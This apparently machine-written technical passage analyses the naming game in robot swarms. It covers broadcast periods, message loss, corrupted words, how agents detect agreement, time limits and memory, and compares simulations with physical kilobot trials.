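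Faster movement should help in that case. If every agent moved, turned and broadcast twice as fast, the same run would take half the time. Restoring the original broadcast period would then multiply that time by about 1.4, to 71% of the original. The number of broadcasts would fall by the same proportion. This prediction assumes that the turning interval hardly matters. The simulations did not test the prediction because all agents moved at 1 cm/s.

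A limit on energy is different from a limit on messages, because agents also use energy to move and listen. If one broadcast costs e joules and everything else uses P watts, the energy per agent up to agreement is

E = eB + PT ≈ c(e/√p + P√p)

Energy use is lowest when p = e/P, where broadcasting uses as much energy as everything else. If a broadcast uses 0.5 joules and the rest of the agent uses 0.05 watts, the best period is 10 seconds. In the example above, each agent would then use 20 joules. At 30 seconds it would send fewer messages but use 23 joules, because it would have to move for longer. For robots whose motors use far more power than their transmitters, saving messages usually wastes energy. Long periods make more sense for devices that drift or are carried, or that can switch off their receivers.

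### Where the square root stops applying

The relation comes from one group size, one speed, one range and a channel that never lost a message. It does not apply to static agents, for which the exponent should be 1, or to groups of 32 to 143 agents in the same arena, where the broadcast period had little effect on the time to reach agreement.

The square-root rule must also fail at very long periods. Once agents mix thoroughly between broadcasts, waiting longer brings no further benefit, and convergence time should grow in proportion to the period. An agent that turns every 50 seconds takes about 50 seconds to drift half the width of the arena, and one that turns every 10 seconds takes about 250. The savings should therefore be running out towards the upper end of the tested range. In the numerical example, extending the square-root rule to periods above 4,000 seconds would predict less than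 one broadcast per agent, too few to reduce 30 words to one.

Periods below 1 second are no safer. At 0.1 seconds, every simulated agent would broadcast in every step, and a physical channel might fill up well before the period became that short. Walls and collisions add uncertainty because they slow the mixing that makes longer periods efficient.

A designer can measure the exponent by running trials at two periods, then dividing the logarithm of the ratio of agreement times by the logarithm of the ratio of periods. Suppose the slow run in the example, with a period of 30 seconds, takes 420 seconds instead of the predicted 346. The exponent is then ln(2.1)/ln(3), or about 0.68. At that exponent, the period must be at most 24 seconds to meet the six-minute limit and at least 48 seconds to stay within 12 broadcasts. The 30-second period, which seemed to meet both limits, therefore meets neither.

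## Allowing for lost messages

Most simulations of the naming game deliver every message, but real networks can lose a large share. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), robots that warn one another of possible collisions received only about 60% of the messages they should have. The naming game can cope with losses on that scale. Other faults do more damage, so it helps to keep them apart:

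| Fault | Hearer | Speaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost word | Changes nothing | Changes nothing, but keeps a word it has just invented | A wasted exchange |
| Lost reply (ordinary rule) | Updates as usual | Keeps all its words | A success turns into a hearer-only update |
| Corrupted word | Treats the wrong word as the one sent | Deletes its other words if the hearer reports a success | A new word enters the group, or the two agents settle on different words |
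| Postponed transmission | Updates late | Waits for a free channel | The word may be out of date |

Under the ordinary rule, a speaker that gets no reply cannot tell a failure from a lost word or a lost reply, but it doesn't need to because it keeps its words in all three cases. Perumalla's event-based version needs a time limit on waiting for a reply, because an agent starts no new exchange until it receives the reply to its previous one. Without a limit, one lost message would permanently stop the agent from speaking.

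An agent that picks a word and then waits to send it can bring back a name it has since deleted. It should therefore pick its word when the channel becomes free.

### Lost words cost time

Suppose agents in a well-mixed group speak one at a time, and each word is independently lost with probability p. The results below follow from the rules of the game, not from a published study.

Once every agent holds a word, a lost word changes no inventory. The group therefore goes through the same sequence of states as it would without losses, but each step takes 1/(1 − p) times as many exchanges on average, where p is the probability that a word is lost.

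Loss also affects the invention phase. An agent without a word is equally likely to be picked as speaker or hearer. As a speaker it always invents a word, but as a hearer it gets one only with probability 1 − p. The share of agents that invent a word is therefore

1 / (1 + (1 − p)) = 1/(2 − p)

Inventories grow when more words are in circulation. In the balance argument for peak memory, additions and deletions slow by the same factor, so only the number of different words matters. Peak memory grows as the square root of that number, so it increases by a factor of √(2/(2 − p)).

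| Words lost | Exchanges multiplied by | Agents that invent a word | Peak memory multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 53% | 1.03 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 63% | 1.12 |
| 75% | 4 | 80% | 1.26 |

At 40% loss, the group of 1,000 agents that needed 41,000 exchanges would need about 68,000. The group still reaches agreement at any loss rate below 100%. Skipped updates do more harm than lost words because they block only deletions, while a lost word blocks both additions and deletions.

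Random loss also slows agreement less than a shorter range does. If agents on a plane have 12 neighbours and miss 40% of broadcasts at random, each broadcast reaches about seven of them, but a different seven each time. The run should take about 1.7 times as long. Permanently losing five neighbours would multiply the time by almost four, going by the k^−2.6 relation that Lu and colleagues found. A designer therefore can't predict much from an average loss rate without knowing whether a few links account for most of the loss.

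### Lost replies weaken the lead but do not reverse it

Now suppose that every word arrives but each reply is lost with probability q. In the two-word equations, this affects only the gain from speaking, which is multiplied by 1 − q. The lead then grows as

dm/dt = (1 − q/2)·nAB·m

This is the ordinary rule when q = 0 and the hearer-only rule when q = 1. The factor never falls below 1/2, so the word that is ahead tends to win however many replies are lost.

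The slowdown is smaller than the factor alone would produce, because lost replies also leave more agents undecided, and a lead grows faster when more agents are undecided. In an evenly split group, losing 40% of replies lowers the growth rate of a small lead only from about 0.24m to 0.21m.

Near the end of a run, replies do not even save transmissions. If words and replies are each lost with probability p, the number of undecided agents falls at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − p/2) per unit of N exchanges. Almost every word that arrives is then a success and triggers a reply, so each exchange takes 2 − p transmissions, and the rate per transmission is (1 − p)/2. The hearer-only rule, with one transmission per exchange, has the same rate per transmission and needs no time limit, which strengthens the case for using it on an unreliable channel.

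### A little loss helps agents that speak at once

Loss can have a benefit when exchanges overlap. In the earlier example, two agents that always broadcast together took four rounds on average to agree, because undecided agents kept swapping words. Suppose now that each of the two messages in a round is lost independently with probability p, and let r = 1 − p. As before, S, M and U are the expected rounds left from the split, mixed and undecided states:

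S = 1 + r²U + 2prM + p²S

M = 1 + (pr/2)U + ((1 − p + 2p²)/2)M

U = 1 + (r²/2)S + 2prM + p²U

In the first equation, both messages arrive with probability r², leaving both agents undecided. Only one arrives with probability 2pr, leaving one agent with a single word and the other with both. With probability p², neither arrives and nothing changes. Solving the equations gives the second column below. The last column shows what the same pair needs if one agent, picked at random, speaks at a time.

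| Loss | Rounds, both speaking | Broadcasts, both speaking | Broadcasts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.15 | 3.79 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.82 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.97 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.74 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

A swap needs both messages to arrive. If only one does, the agent that receives it drops a word while the other stays undecided, which leaves the pair close to agreement. Moderate loss also shortens the slowest runs. Without loss, 3.1% of pairs still disagree after ten rounds, compared with 1.6% when 15% of messages are lost. Too much loss wastes whole rounds, however, and above about 31% the pair does worse than with no loss.

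The average gain is only 5%, and speaking one at a time is better at every loss rate in the table, so a designer has no reason to add loss on purpose. The gain depends on one message getting through while the other fails. If the two messages are always lost together, loss only causes delay, and the average becomes 4/(1 − p) rounds, or 4.7 at 15% loss.

### Why collisions bunch together

When two agents send at the same moment, both messages are often lost, because the signals can garble each other or a device may be unable to receive while it is sending. Two agents that keep sending at the same times could therefore miss each other's words indefinitely.

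Kilobots reduce this risk with carrier sensing and exponential back-off, as *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* explains. A robot listens before it sends. If the channel is busy, it waits for a random number of short time slots and tries again. The range of possible waits grows exponentially with each failed attempt, for example from 0 to 1 slots, then 0 to 3, then 0 to 7. The waits therefore stay short unless many robots are competing, in which case they spread out until the messages fit.

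In the naming game, back-off saves messages and also turns two simultaneous broadcasts into successive ones, so the second agent can hear the first before it picks a word. In the two-agent example, that would more than halve the number of broadcasts. This may partly explain why physical kilobots sometimes agreed sooner than simulated ones that lost no messages.

Carrier sensing cannot prevent every collision. Two agents may start transmitting at the same instant, or they may be out of range of each other but within range of the same hearer. If agents are scattered at random and can sense one another only within communication range, 41% of the pairs among a hearer's neighbours are out of range of each other. Ignoring distant messages in software, as the kilobots did, doesn't help, because those messages still occupy the channel.

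The number of collisions depends on how many agents are competing, so losses concentrate where agents are dense. Cazenille, Macabre and Bredeche (2025), in *Pogosim*, measured this on Pogobots, which are 6 cm robots that communicate by infrared. They varied the number of robots in range of one another, the message size and the chance that each robot sent a message in each of 60 time steps per second, and fitted a formula to the share of messages received. For a two-byte word with its three-byte header, the formula gives:

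| Messages per second from each robot | 2 robots in range | 5 robots | 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 30 | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| 60 | 96% | 76% | 23% |

The formula's predictions differ from the measurements by about 7 percentage points on average, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry. Density hardly matters at low sending rates, but at high rates a program that works for a pair of robots loses most of its messages in a crowd. Longer messages are lost more often. With five robots sending 60 times a second, a ten-byte word would lower reception from 76% to 67%, which is a reason to send short code numbers instead of spelled-out names.

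Message loss concentrated in crowds probably harms a naming game less than the same average loss spread evenly, because neighbours in a crowd mostly repeat a word they already share. Messages that carry a word across areas with few agents face less competition for the channel. But agents move in and out of crowds, and *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) stresses that movement keeps changing both who is connected and who competes for the channel. It recommends that swarms limit what they send, and how often, to what the task needs.

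### Sending a word again

The usual remedy for lost messages is to send each one several times. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* calculates that if 40% of messages are lost, the chance that at least one of five copies arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. That holds only if the losses are independent, and five copies sent into the same crowd or past the same obstacle may all fail. The copies also add to the traffic. On the Pogobot figures, going from 6 messages a second to 30 would lower reception among ten robots from 97% to 71%.

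Sending copies of a message also changes how the hearer updates its words in a naming game. The first copy of an unknown word counts as a failure, so the hearer adds the word, and the second counts as a success, so the hearer deletes all its other words. At 40% loss, at least two of the five copies arrive 91% of the time. When they do, the hearer adopts the last word it heard, which turns the game into the much slower voter model.

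Agents that resend messages should number them so that hearers can ignore the extra copies. Not resending is simpler, because an agent's next ordinary broadcast gives its neighbours another chance to hear from it.

### Corrupted words

A corrupted word is worse than a lost one because it supports a name that the speaker didn't send. The simplest case has two words, the hearer-only rule and a probability e that a hearer receives the wrong one of the two. Reworking the two-word equations with this error gives, for a small lead in an evenly split group,

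dm/dt = (1/6 − 4e/3)·m

The lead grows only if the corruption rate e is below 1/8. Above that rate, the group stays divided, whereas losing 1/8 of words would only make the run about 14% longer. Even when e is below 1/8, agreement is never complete. At e = 0.01, about 98% of agents hold only the leading word at any moment, and nearly all the others hold both words.

Lou and Chen (2014), in *Naming game with learning errors in communications*, simulated a game with many more possible errors. Their 2,000 agents followed the ordinary rule on random, small-world and hub-dominated networks, and a corrupted word became a random one from a vocabulary of 10,000. In the first version, an agent could mishear only until it had spoken once. Convergence time then mostly stayed within 10% of the error-free figure, even at an error rate of 50%. But memory use rose, and the peak number of different words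 grew in proportion to the error rate. An error rate of 10% nearly doubled the number of different words for much of the run.

In the second version, errors never stopped. Lou and Chen raised the error rate in steps of 0.0001 until the agents in a run failed to agree within 10 million exchanges. They first failed at rates between 0.0061 and 0.0067 on the random and small-world networks, and between about 0.0068 and 0.0073 on the hub-dominated ones.

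These thresholds probably depend more on the size of the group and the deadline than on the network. Suppose a well-mixed group of N agents has almost agreed, and a share ρ of words is corrupted. Each error leaves one hearer with an extra word. That hearer passes the extra word on at a rate of 1/2 per unit of N exchanges and drops it at a rate of 3/2. On average, ρN agents hold an extra word, and the chance that none does at a given moment is (2/3)^(2ρN). For 2,000 agents and a deadline of 10 million exchanges, this predicts 15 moments of full agreement at an error rate of 0.005, fewer than two at 0.0065, and 0.2 at 0.008. The simulated thresholds fall where the expected number of these moments drops towards one. The threshold should therefore be about half as high for a group twice as large, and slightly higher with a longer deadline.

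The remedy is to detect corrupted words and discard them, so that they count as lost. Pogobots attach a 32-bit checksum to each message, a number computed from its contents that the receiver can recompute and compare. If damage is random, only about one damaged message in four billion passes this check. A checksum does not protect against an attacker who alters the message and recomputes the checksum, so hostile settings also require authentication.

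Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, studied how swarms cope with false information when one option is better than the other. Their robots had to find the more common of two floor colours. Under one rule, direct-switch, a robot copies the opinion of a random neighbour. Under the other, cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes uncommitted and falls silent, then adopts the next opinion it hears. The researchers simulated 100 kilobots and ran 24 trials with 50 physical ones.

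With colours split 52 to 48, direct-switch produced a stable majority only when at most 5% of updates used information that didn't come from the robots' peers. With a 55 to 45 split, the limit was 10%. Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority up to about 40%, as long as robots treated false information like any other message, but it sometimes settled on the wrong colour.

In these trials, robots occasionally took the colour of the floor beneath them instead of listening to a neighbour. No messages were corrupted, but Zakir and colleagues show that corrupted messages would have the same effect in equations for a large, well-mixed swarm. They caution that small or scattered swarms could behave differently.

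As in cross-inhibition, an agent in the naming game passes through an undecided state before it changes its word. For two equally good options, the 40% limit means that 40% of messages are replaced by one of the two at random. By the same measure, the hearer-only naming game tolerates 25%, since half of the replaced messages happen to be right. It does worse because its undecided agents keep sending the losing word, while uncommitted robots in cross-inhibition stay silent.

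### When swarms do better with less communication

Swarm researchers have found that restricted communication can help or hurt, depending on what the messages are for.

The task closest to leader election appears in *Buzz* (2015), which introduces a programming language for robot swarms. Simulated robots had to agree on the highest identity number in the group. With 1,000 robots and 75% of messages lost, they did so within 15 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Loss had a visible effect only at 95%. But each robot needs to receive the highest number only once, because no other number can replace it. In a naming game, an agent can later drop a word it has received, and the run takes longer.

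Siemensma and Haghighat (2024), in *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots*, report that message loss changed which communication method worked better. Their robots sampled a floor of 25 tiles and decided whether most of them vibrated. As the swarm grew from 5 robots to 10, the share of radio messages lost rose from 0% to 7.5%, and robots that broadcast their final decision outperformed robots that kept broadcasting raw observations by a growing margin. This advantage was absent from the loss-free simulations. They attribute it to loss leaving robots with different evidence, so that the first to decide could sway the others. Swarm size changed at the same time, however, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. The losses were also not random, because the radio software arranged the robots in a hierarchy in which some had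 to relay messages for others, and robots could not monitor the network continuously while sensing.

Fewer messages can also help a swarm correct its mistakes. In a task with 100 simulated and 50 physical kilobots, Zakir, Dorigo and Reina (2024) found that some miscommunication made cross-inhibition more accurate. Without miscommunication, the swarm reached a consensus so stable that it could not correct a wrong choice. Talamali and colleagues' finding that swarms with fewer links adapt better when the best option changes also held for 50 physical kilobots.

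The rule in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026) is the closest in form to that of the naming game. Each simulated agent holds a set of possible states of the world. In the most precise version of the rule, two agents that meet keep the states they have in common, or combine their sets if they share none. A hearer in the naming game treats a single word the same way. Liu and colleagues found that learning was robust to noisy evidence and different starting beliefs when agents communicated relatively infrequently.

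In the last three studies, the agents also gather evidence from their surroundings, and there is a right answer to find. Talking less gives that evidence more time to influence their decisions. Agents in a naming game have no evidence to gather, and the designer wants a consensus that resists change. These results therefore don't justify accepting lost messages in a naming game, where any benefit from losing them has to come from fewer swapped words or a less crowded channel.

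### Building and testing for loss

A design for an unreliable channel needs only a few additions to the basic loop:

1. Use the hearer-only rule. If the speaker needs replies for another reason, give it a time limit.
2. Add a checksum and discard any message that fails it.
3. Number each agent's messages. Hearers can then ignore copies, and gaps in the numbering show how many messages from each sender went missing.
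4. Pick the word when the channel is free, and vary the time between broadcasts.
5. Record loss by link and by number of neighbours, at the planned broadcast period. If a few links fail almost always, treat them as absent when calculating the average degree.
6. If loss rises steeply in crowds, lengthen the broadcast period or lower the transmission power before adding repeats.

The simulator should then lose messages in the same pattern. *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* identifies uncertain reception and back-off as the features missing from its simulations. A fixed loss rate is a reasonable first test, but it would not capture the crowding that the Pogobot measurements show. A second test should make the chance of loss depend on how many agents within range are sending, and a third should make colliding messages fail together.

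## Deciding when the group has agreed

A researcher running a simulation can read every inventory and see when the last one shrinks to the winning word, but an agent sees only its own exchanges. Suppose half of 5,000 stationary agents hold *tavo* and the other half, across the arena, hold *miru*. An agent far from the border hears *tavo* from all its neighbours and every exchange succeeds, just as would happen if the whole group had agreed on *tavo*.

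No program lets agents that don't know the size of their group detect agreement without some chance of error. Suppose the agents announce agreement after some sequence of exchanges that can occur among ten agents. In a group of 20, there is some chance that each half talks only among itself for that long, settles on a different word from the other half, and announces agreement.

Computer scientists have proved stronger results for population protocols, models of simple agents that update when they meet in pairs. *Efficient size estimation and impossibility of termination in uniform dense population protocols* (2018) shows that agents cannot reliably signal the end of a task that takes more than constant time if they run the same program whatever the group size and start without a leader. This holds however much memory they have. In *Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* (2026), agents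 almost always work out the correct size of their network, but an agent with the right number can't tell whether that number will change.

A practical test therefore needs an outside observer or extra information, or it has to accept some risk of error.

### Reading every inventory

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) defines consensus as the moment when only one distinct word remains. A run can meet that condition after its first exchange, so the observer also has to check that every agent holds exactly one word.

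A group may meet the stricter test later than a user needs. If one agent has no neighbours, a group of 1,000 fails the test even though the other 999 already share a name.

Baronchelli and colleagues measure partial agreement with the overlap. For each pair of agents, they divide the number of shared words by the product of the two inventory sizes, then average over all pairs. The overlap reaches 1 only when everyone holds the same single word. It is 1/2 if everyone holds the same two words, and also about 1/2 if the group has split into two equal clusters.

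### Counting recent successes

A success rate is easier to collect, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* counts a run as converged when its recent success rate exceeds 0.98. In a well-mixed group playing the ordinary game, this happens only slightly before everyone agrees. Suppose every agent holds A, and a share c of them are undecided because they also hold B. An exchange fails only if an undecided agent sends B to an agent without it, which happens with probability c(1 − c)/2. The success rate reaches 0.98 when c is about 4%, so a group of 10,000 counts as converged while about 400 agents are still undecided, and that number is falling fast.

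On a plane, the same threshold can miss a group split in half. If a straight border crosses a square of side L and agents have range d, the share of neighbouring pairs that straddle the border is 4d/(3πL). With 5,000 agents and an average of 12 neighbours, d is 2.8% of L, so about 1.2% of words fail and the success rate is 98.8%. With 1,000 agents, the same split gives 97.4%, which does not pass. A fixed threshold therefore becomes more lenient as the group grows. (This estimate ignores undecided agents along the border.)

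The group may also never pass the test. If 1% of words arrive corrupted in the two-word, hearer-only game, about 2% of exchanges fail even after the group has agreed as fully as it can. A large group would then almost never reach a threshold of 0.99.

Waiting for the number of words to stop falling is also unreliable, because the number can level off before the group agrees on one. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, ran the ordinary game 10,000 times on a network of friendships among 1,127 school students. They stopped each run when agents had spoken 10,000 times on average. Only 10% of runs ended with one word, while 35% ended with two and 55% with three. Agents did reach agreement on a comparison network with the same size, average degree and clustering but no separate communities.

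*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* distinguishes settling from agreeing. It counts a run as settled once the number of conventions in use stays no more than half a convention above its final level. When language-model agents remembered their last ten interactions, centralised networks settled after about 190 rounds and decentralised ones after about 615, but the centralised networks had more conventions still in use.

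### Gathering reports

One device can collect a summary from every agent, as a special process does in Perumalla's simulator. It declares agreement when the merged list contains one word and the average and largest inventory sizes are both one. Groups of agents could send fewer messages by reporting only after they agree internally, a condition that Perumalla calls "necessary, but not sufficient" for global agreement.

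In a real network, reports describe different moments, which can produce a false agreement. Suppose P holds A, Q holds both A and B, and both follow the hearer-only rule:

1. P reports that it holds only A.
2. Q sends B to P, which now holds both words.
3. P sends A to Q, which deletes B.
4. Q reports that it holds only A.

Both reports name A alone, but P still holds B and the pair could yet settle on it.

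Collecting twice removes this error. Each agent counts the changes to its inventory and includes the count in its report. The collector waits for every report, then waits longer than the longest possible transmission delay, including any wait for a free channel, and asks again. If all the reports name the same single word and no count has changed, the agreement is final, because no agent sent a different word between the two collections and any sent earlier would have arrived and changed a count.

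This proof assumes that no words are corrupted and that the collector knows how many agents exist. Lost reports only delay the proof, but a broken robot blocks it until someone removes that robot from the list.

### Falling silent

Lu and colleagues suggested that agents could stop broadcasting once all their neighbours agree with them. On a fixed, connected network, if every agent has stopped, the whole group must agree, because a chain of matching neighbours links any two agents. But an agent can only observe whether agents within its own range have stopped. Agents in the middle of a cluster stop long before the borders between clusters disappear, so they have to start broadcasting again if they hear a different word.

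Without replies, an agent can also fall silent too early, because a neighbour that sends *tavo* may hold *miru* as well. One extra bit in each message, showing whether the sender holds a single word, fixes this. If message loss makes an agent miss its neighbour's last broadcast before that neighbour falls silent, the agent may keep waiting for confirmation and never fall silent itself.

Agents that move should broadcast less often instead of going completely silent. Otherwise, two clusters with different words can fall silent while out of range of each other, then drift together without discovering that they disagree.

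### Setting a time limit

An agent can decide on its own that the group has agreed by waiting for a fixed time and then treating its word as the group's. The designer has to set this time limit from slow runs, because a limit based on the average run would end too early in the slower ones.

For static agents on a plane, Lu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of convergence times grew with group size at the same rate as the mean. They also did 100,000 runs across three group sizes, with an average of 50 neighbours per agent. When they divided each time by the mean for its group size, the three distributions fell on the same curve, with an exponential tail. A time limit set at a given multiple of the mean should therefore fail about equally often at each of these sizes.

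Calculating that failure rate requires an assumption about the rest of the curve. Suppose no run finishes before some time t₀, and the share still unfinished then falls exponentially. If μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, t₀ = μ − σ and the share unfinished at time t is

e^(−(t − μ + σ)/σ)

At t = μ this is e^(−1), or 37%, whatever the value of σ. A limit set at the mean would therefore cut off more than a third of runs. To reduce the failure rate to ε, the limit must be

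T = μ + σ(ln(1/ε) − 1)

| Runs allowed to fail | Limit if σ = μ | Limit if σ = μ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.0 × mean | 1.0 × mean |
| 10% | 2.3 × mean | 1.7 × mean |
| 5% | 3.0 × mean | 2.0 × mean |
| 1% | 4.6 × mean | 2.8 × mean |
| 0.1% | 6.9 × mean | 4.0 × mean |

For example, 1,000 static agents that broadcast once a second might need 300 seconds on average to agree (an invented figure). A 1% failure rate then requires a time limit of about 840 seconds if the standard deviation across trials is 150 seconds, or about 1,380 seconds if it is 300 seconds. With 5,000 agents at the same density, either limit would be 5.9 times as long under the N^1.1 relation.

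A designer can set the time limit to the length of the slowest trial run, which avoids assuming a distribution for run times. If trials and real runs happen under the same conditions, the next run has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of taking longer than the slowest of n trials. Using the slowest of 20 trials therefore gives a failure rate of about 5%, and a 1% rate needs 99 trials. These rates are averages over possible sets of trials, so an unlucky set can still give a limit that is too short.

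A time limit that is too short can leave many agents in disagreement. In ten separate runs, Baronchelli and colleagues recorded when each of 100,000 well-mixed agents last deleted a word. These times could differ much more between two runs than among the agents within either run. A limit based on a fast run could therefore expire before most agents in a slow run have settled.

Unfinished trials also have to count towards the estimate. Suppose times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 300 seconds. If a researcher stops every trial at 300 seconds and averages only the finished ones, the result is only 125 seconds. For exponential times, the researcher can correct this by dividing the total running time of all trials by the number that finished.

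Plotting the share of unfinished runs on a logarithmic scale against time helps check the assumption. A straight tail means the share is falling exponentially, which supports an exponential limit. A curve that levels off suggests that some runs are stuck, as on the school network, where extending the limit would help little. When Lu and colleagues added enough agents with a fixed word to that network, the unfinished share fell exponentially.

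### Sizing the inventory

Each device needs room for the longest list it may hold, but published memory figures often describe an average. *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* reports the maximum number of words that each agent needs, averaged over the group. Other studies measure the peak total across the group, which can be divided by the number of agents. The four-agent game at the start of this account peaked at six words in total, or 1.5 per agent, but every agent held two words at some point. The average individual peak was therefore two, and a device with room for only one word would have overflowed.

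The difference can be much larger in a big group. For 1,000 well-mixed agents, the balance argument gives about 16 words per agent at the peak. But an agent keeps every different word it hears until its first success. Baronchelli and colleagues found that some agents had their first success only shortly before the whole group agreed, so their lists can keep growing after the group's total has started to fall.

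The next run has at most a 1% chance of producing an inventory larger than any agent held in 99 trials, by the same reasoning as for time. Some spare room is still worthwhile if the real network may be denser than those in the trials.

The storage format also affects how much memory is needed. Perumalla's program switches between a list of numbers and a row of bits, with one bit for every possible word. For a fixed vocabulary of 1,000 words, the row takes 125 bytes, about as much as 31 four-byte numbers. The list is smaller for short inventories, while the row puts a firm limit on memory.

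If memory is too small even for this, the designer can cap each agent's inventory. In a supplement to their school study, Lu and colleagues made hearers with full inventories drop their oldest word to make room for a new one. Caps of two or more words made very little difference to the late stages of agreement or to convergence times, on either the friendship or the comparison network. Both networks averaged 8.8 neighbours per agent, so the square-root relation between neighbours and memory gives about three words for an average agent.

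A cap of one turns the game into the voter model. This made agreement much slower on the comparison network, but on the friendship network it removed the stable clusters that had kept several words in use.

*Agreement dynamics of finite-memory language games on networks* (2008) found that, with capped inventories, convergence was fastest at a particular average degree and slower above or below it. Increasing the range can therefore slow agreement when memory is short. Trials that vary range should use the same inventory cap as the final devices.

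An agent whose memory is full should drop a word rather than refuse a new one. Suppose P holds A and B, Q holds C and D, and each has room for only two words. They can never agree if they refuse new words, but they still can if they drop their oldest word instead, because sending A twice leaves the hearer with only A.

### What to report about a run

Two systems can be compared only if their reports give the same basic details:

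| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Test | What counted as agreement, how often it was checked, and who could see the inventories |
| Rule | Who deletes words after a success, and whether words go to one hearer or to everyone in range |
| Time | Exchanges, broadcasts per agent or seconds, with the broadcast period if time is in seconds |
| Memory | Peak total, average individual peak or largest inventory, plus any cap and how often agents reached it |
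| Runs | The number of independent runs for each setting, and the spread of results as well as the mean |
| Unfinished runs | The time limit, how many runs reached it, and how many words they still held |
| Loss | The share of words and replies lost, whether it was measured or assumed, and whether losses were concentrated in crowds |

If none of n runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) used 20 trials for each setting and a consensus threshold of 0.95. Even if all 20 trials succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* used 1,000 runs for most settings, which lowers this limit to 0.3% if none fails.

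Runs that stop for reasons unrelated to agreement need a separate count. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* scheduled 20 runs for each setting and kept 18, because the connection to the language model failed during some of them. Leaving those runs out should not bias the results, since the failures did not depend on what the agents were doing, but leaving out runs that reached the time limit would bias them.

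## Running it on robots and comparing with simulation

Most of the simulated agents so far have been points that turn instantly and pass through one another. Real robots take up space, need time to turn and get stuck against walls. *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* tested how much these differences matter by running the same hearer-only game on moving points, simulated robots with bodies, and physical kilobots.

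### The kilobot and the three levels

*Simulating Kilobots within ARGoS* (Pinciroli, Talamali and colleagues, 2018) describes the kilobot as a disc 3.3 cm across that stands on three rigid legs. Two vibrating motors shake it forward at about 1 cm/s. If only one motor runs, the robot pivots. It communicates with other robots up to about 15 cm away by bouncing infrared light off the floor. It has a coloured light to show its state but no sensor for avoiding obstacles, so it runs into walls and other robots.

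The simulated robots ran in ARGoS, a robot simulator with a physics engine that works out what happens when bodies collide. Each level includes more of the real robot than the one before:

| Feature | Points | Simulated robots | Physical kilobots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | None | Yes | Yes |
| Walls | None, because opposite edges join | Yes | Yes |
| Turning | Instant | 36° per second | Calibrated to match the simulation |
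| Motion error | None | Random, redrawn at every simulation step | Random, plus a lasting bias in each robot |
| Handling of messages | In steps of 0.1 s | In steps of 0.1 s | On arrival |
| Back-off when the channel is busy | None | None | Yes |
| Lost messages | None | None | Some, but nobody measured how many |

The simulated robots therefore tested the effect of bodies and movement but not of unreliable communication.

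### What bodies change

The simulated robots generally took longer to agree than the points. In a 1 m arena with a turning interval of 50 seconds, convergence time stayed about the same for groups of 32 to 143 robots, whatever the broadcast period. Adding points to the same arena made them agree sooner.

Collisions slow agreement because they reduce mixing. If 143 robots moved freely in the 1 m arena, each would touch another about every 8 seconds, after travelling about 8 cm. A point-sized agent with a 50-second turning interval travels 50 cm before it turns. The robots can't detect collisions, so a robot that hits something keeps pushing until its next turn. Robots that block one another form a cluster and soon agree on a word, but they rarely meet robots from other clusters. A longer turning interval keeps them stuck for longer.

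Turning less often helped the points or made little difference to them, but above 143 agents it slowed the simulated robots. A designer who has used point simulations to choose a long turning interval should therefore test shorter ones on robots that can't detect collisions.

Turning time also reduces mixing. A random turn averages 90°, which takes 2.5 seconds at 36° per second. If the turning interval counts only straight movement, a robot with an interval of 2.5 seconds spends half its time turning and spreads out half as fast as a point that turns instantly. With an interval of 50 seconds, it spends only about 5% of its time turning. Turning time therefore matters most at short intervals, unlike collisions, which matter most at long ones.

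Physical bodies both slowed agreement and reduced memory use, because they made robots travel less and so hear fewer different words. Only the few robots on the borders between clusters held more than two words at once. Lower memory use therefore doesn't mean that a swarm is agreeing efficiently.

The comparison can't show how much of the slowdown came from collisions, because the simulated robots were also enclosed by walls, turned slowly and moved with some noise. Simulating point agents inside walls, and then point agents that take time to turn, would separate these effects.

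The simulation also left out a lasting bias in how each robot moves. Pinciroli and colleagues told 120 calibrated kilobots to move straight for a minute and found that the speed of each side was typically off by 1.86 mm/s. At the robot's nominal speeds, an error of that size on each side makes it curve by about 6° per second. After 2.5 seconds it is 15° off course. After 50 seconds it has turned about 300° and is only 10 cm from where it started, instead of 50 cm. The 2016 simulation redrew the errors at every step, so they mostly cancelled out. Real kilobots with long turning intervals should therefore mix even less than the simulated ones.

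### The physical trials

The physical trials took place in a 45 cm square arena with 5, 20 or 35 kilobots. The broadcast period and the turning interval were always equal, at 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds. *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network* reports 20 runs for each of the nine combinations, 180 in all, and compares them with 200 runs of each simulation. The physical robots started from positions generated by the simulator, so differences in layout should not have biased the comparison. A robot lit up in its word's colour when it held exactly one word and stayed dark otherwise, so an observer could see when the whole group had agreed.

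The physical and simulated robots took similar times to converge, both slightly longer than the points. With an interval of 2.5 seconds, the physical robots generally reached agreement sooner than the simulated ones, but this was not always so at longer intervals.

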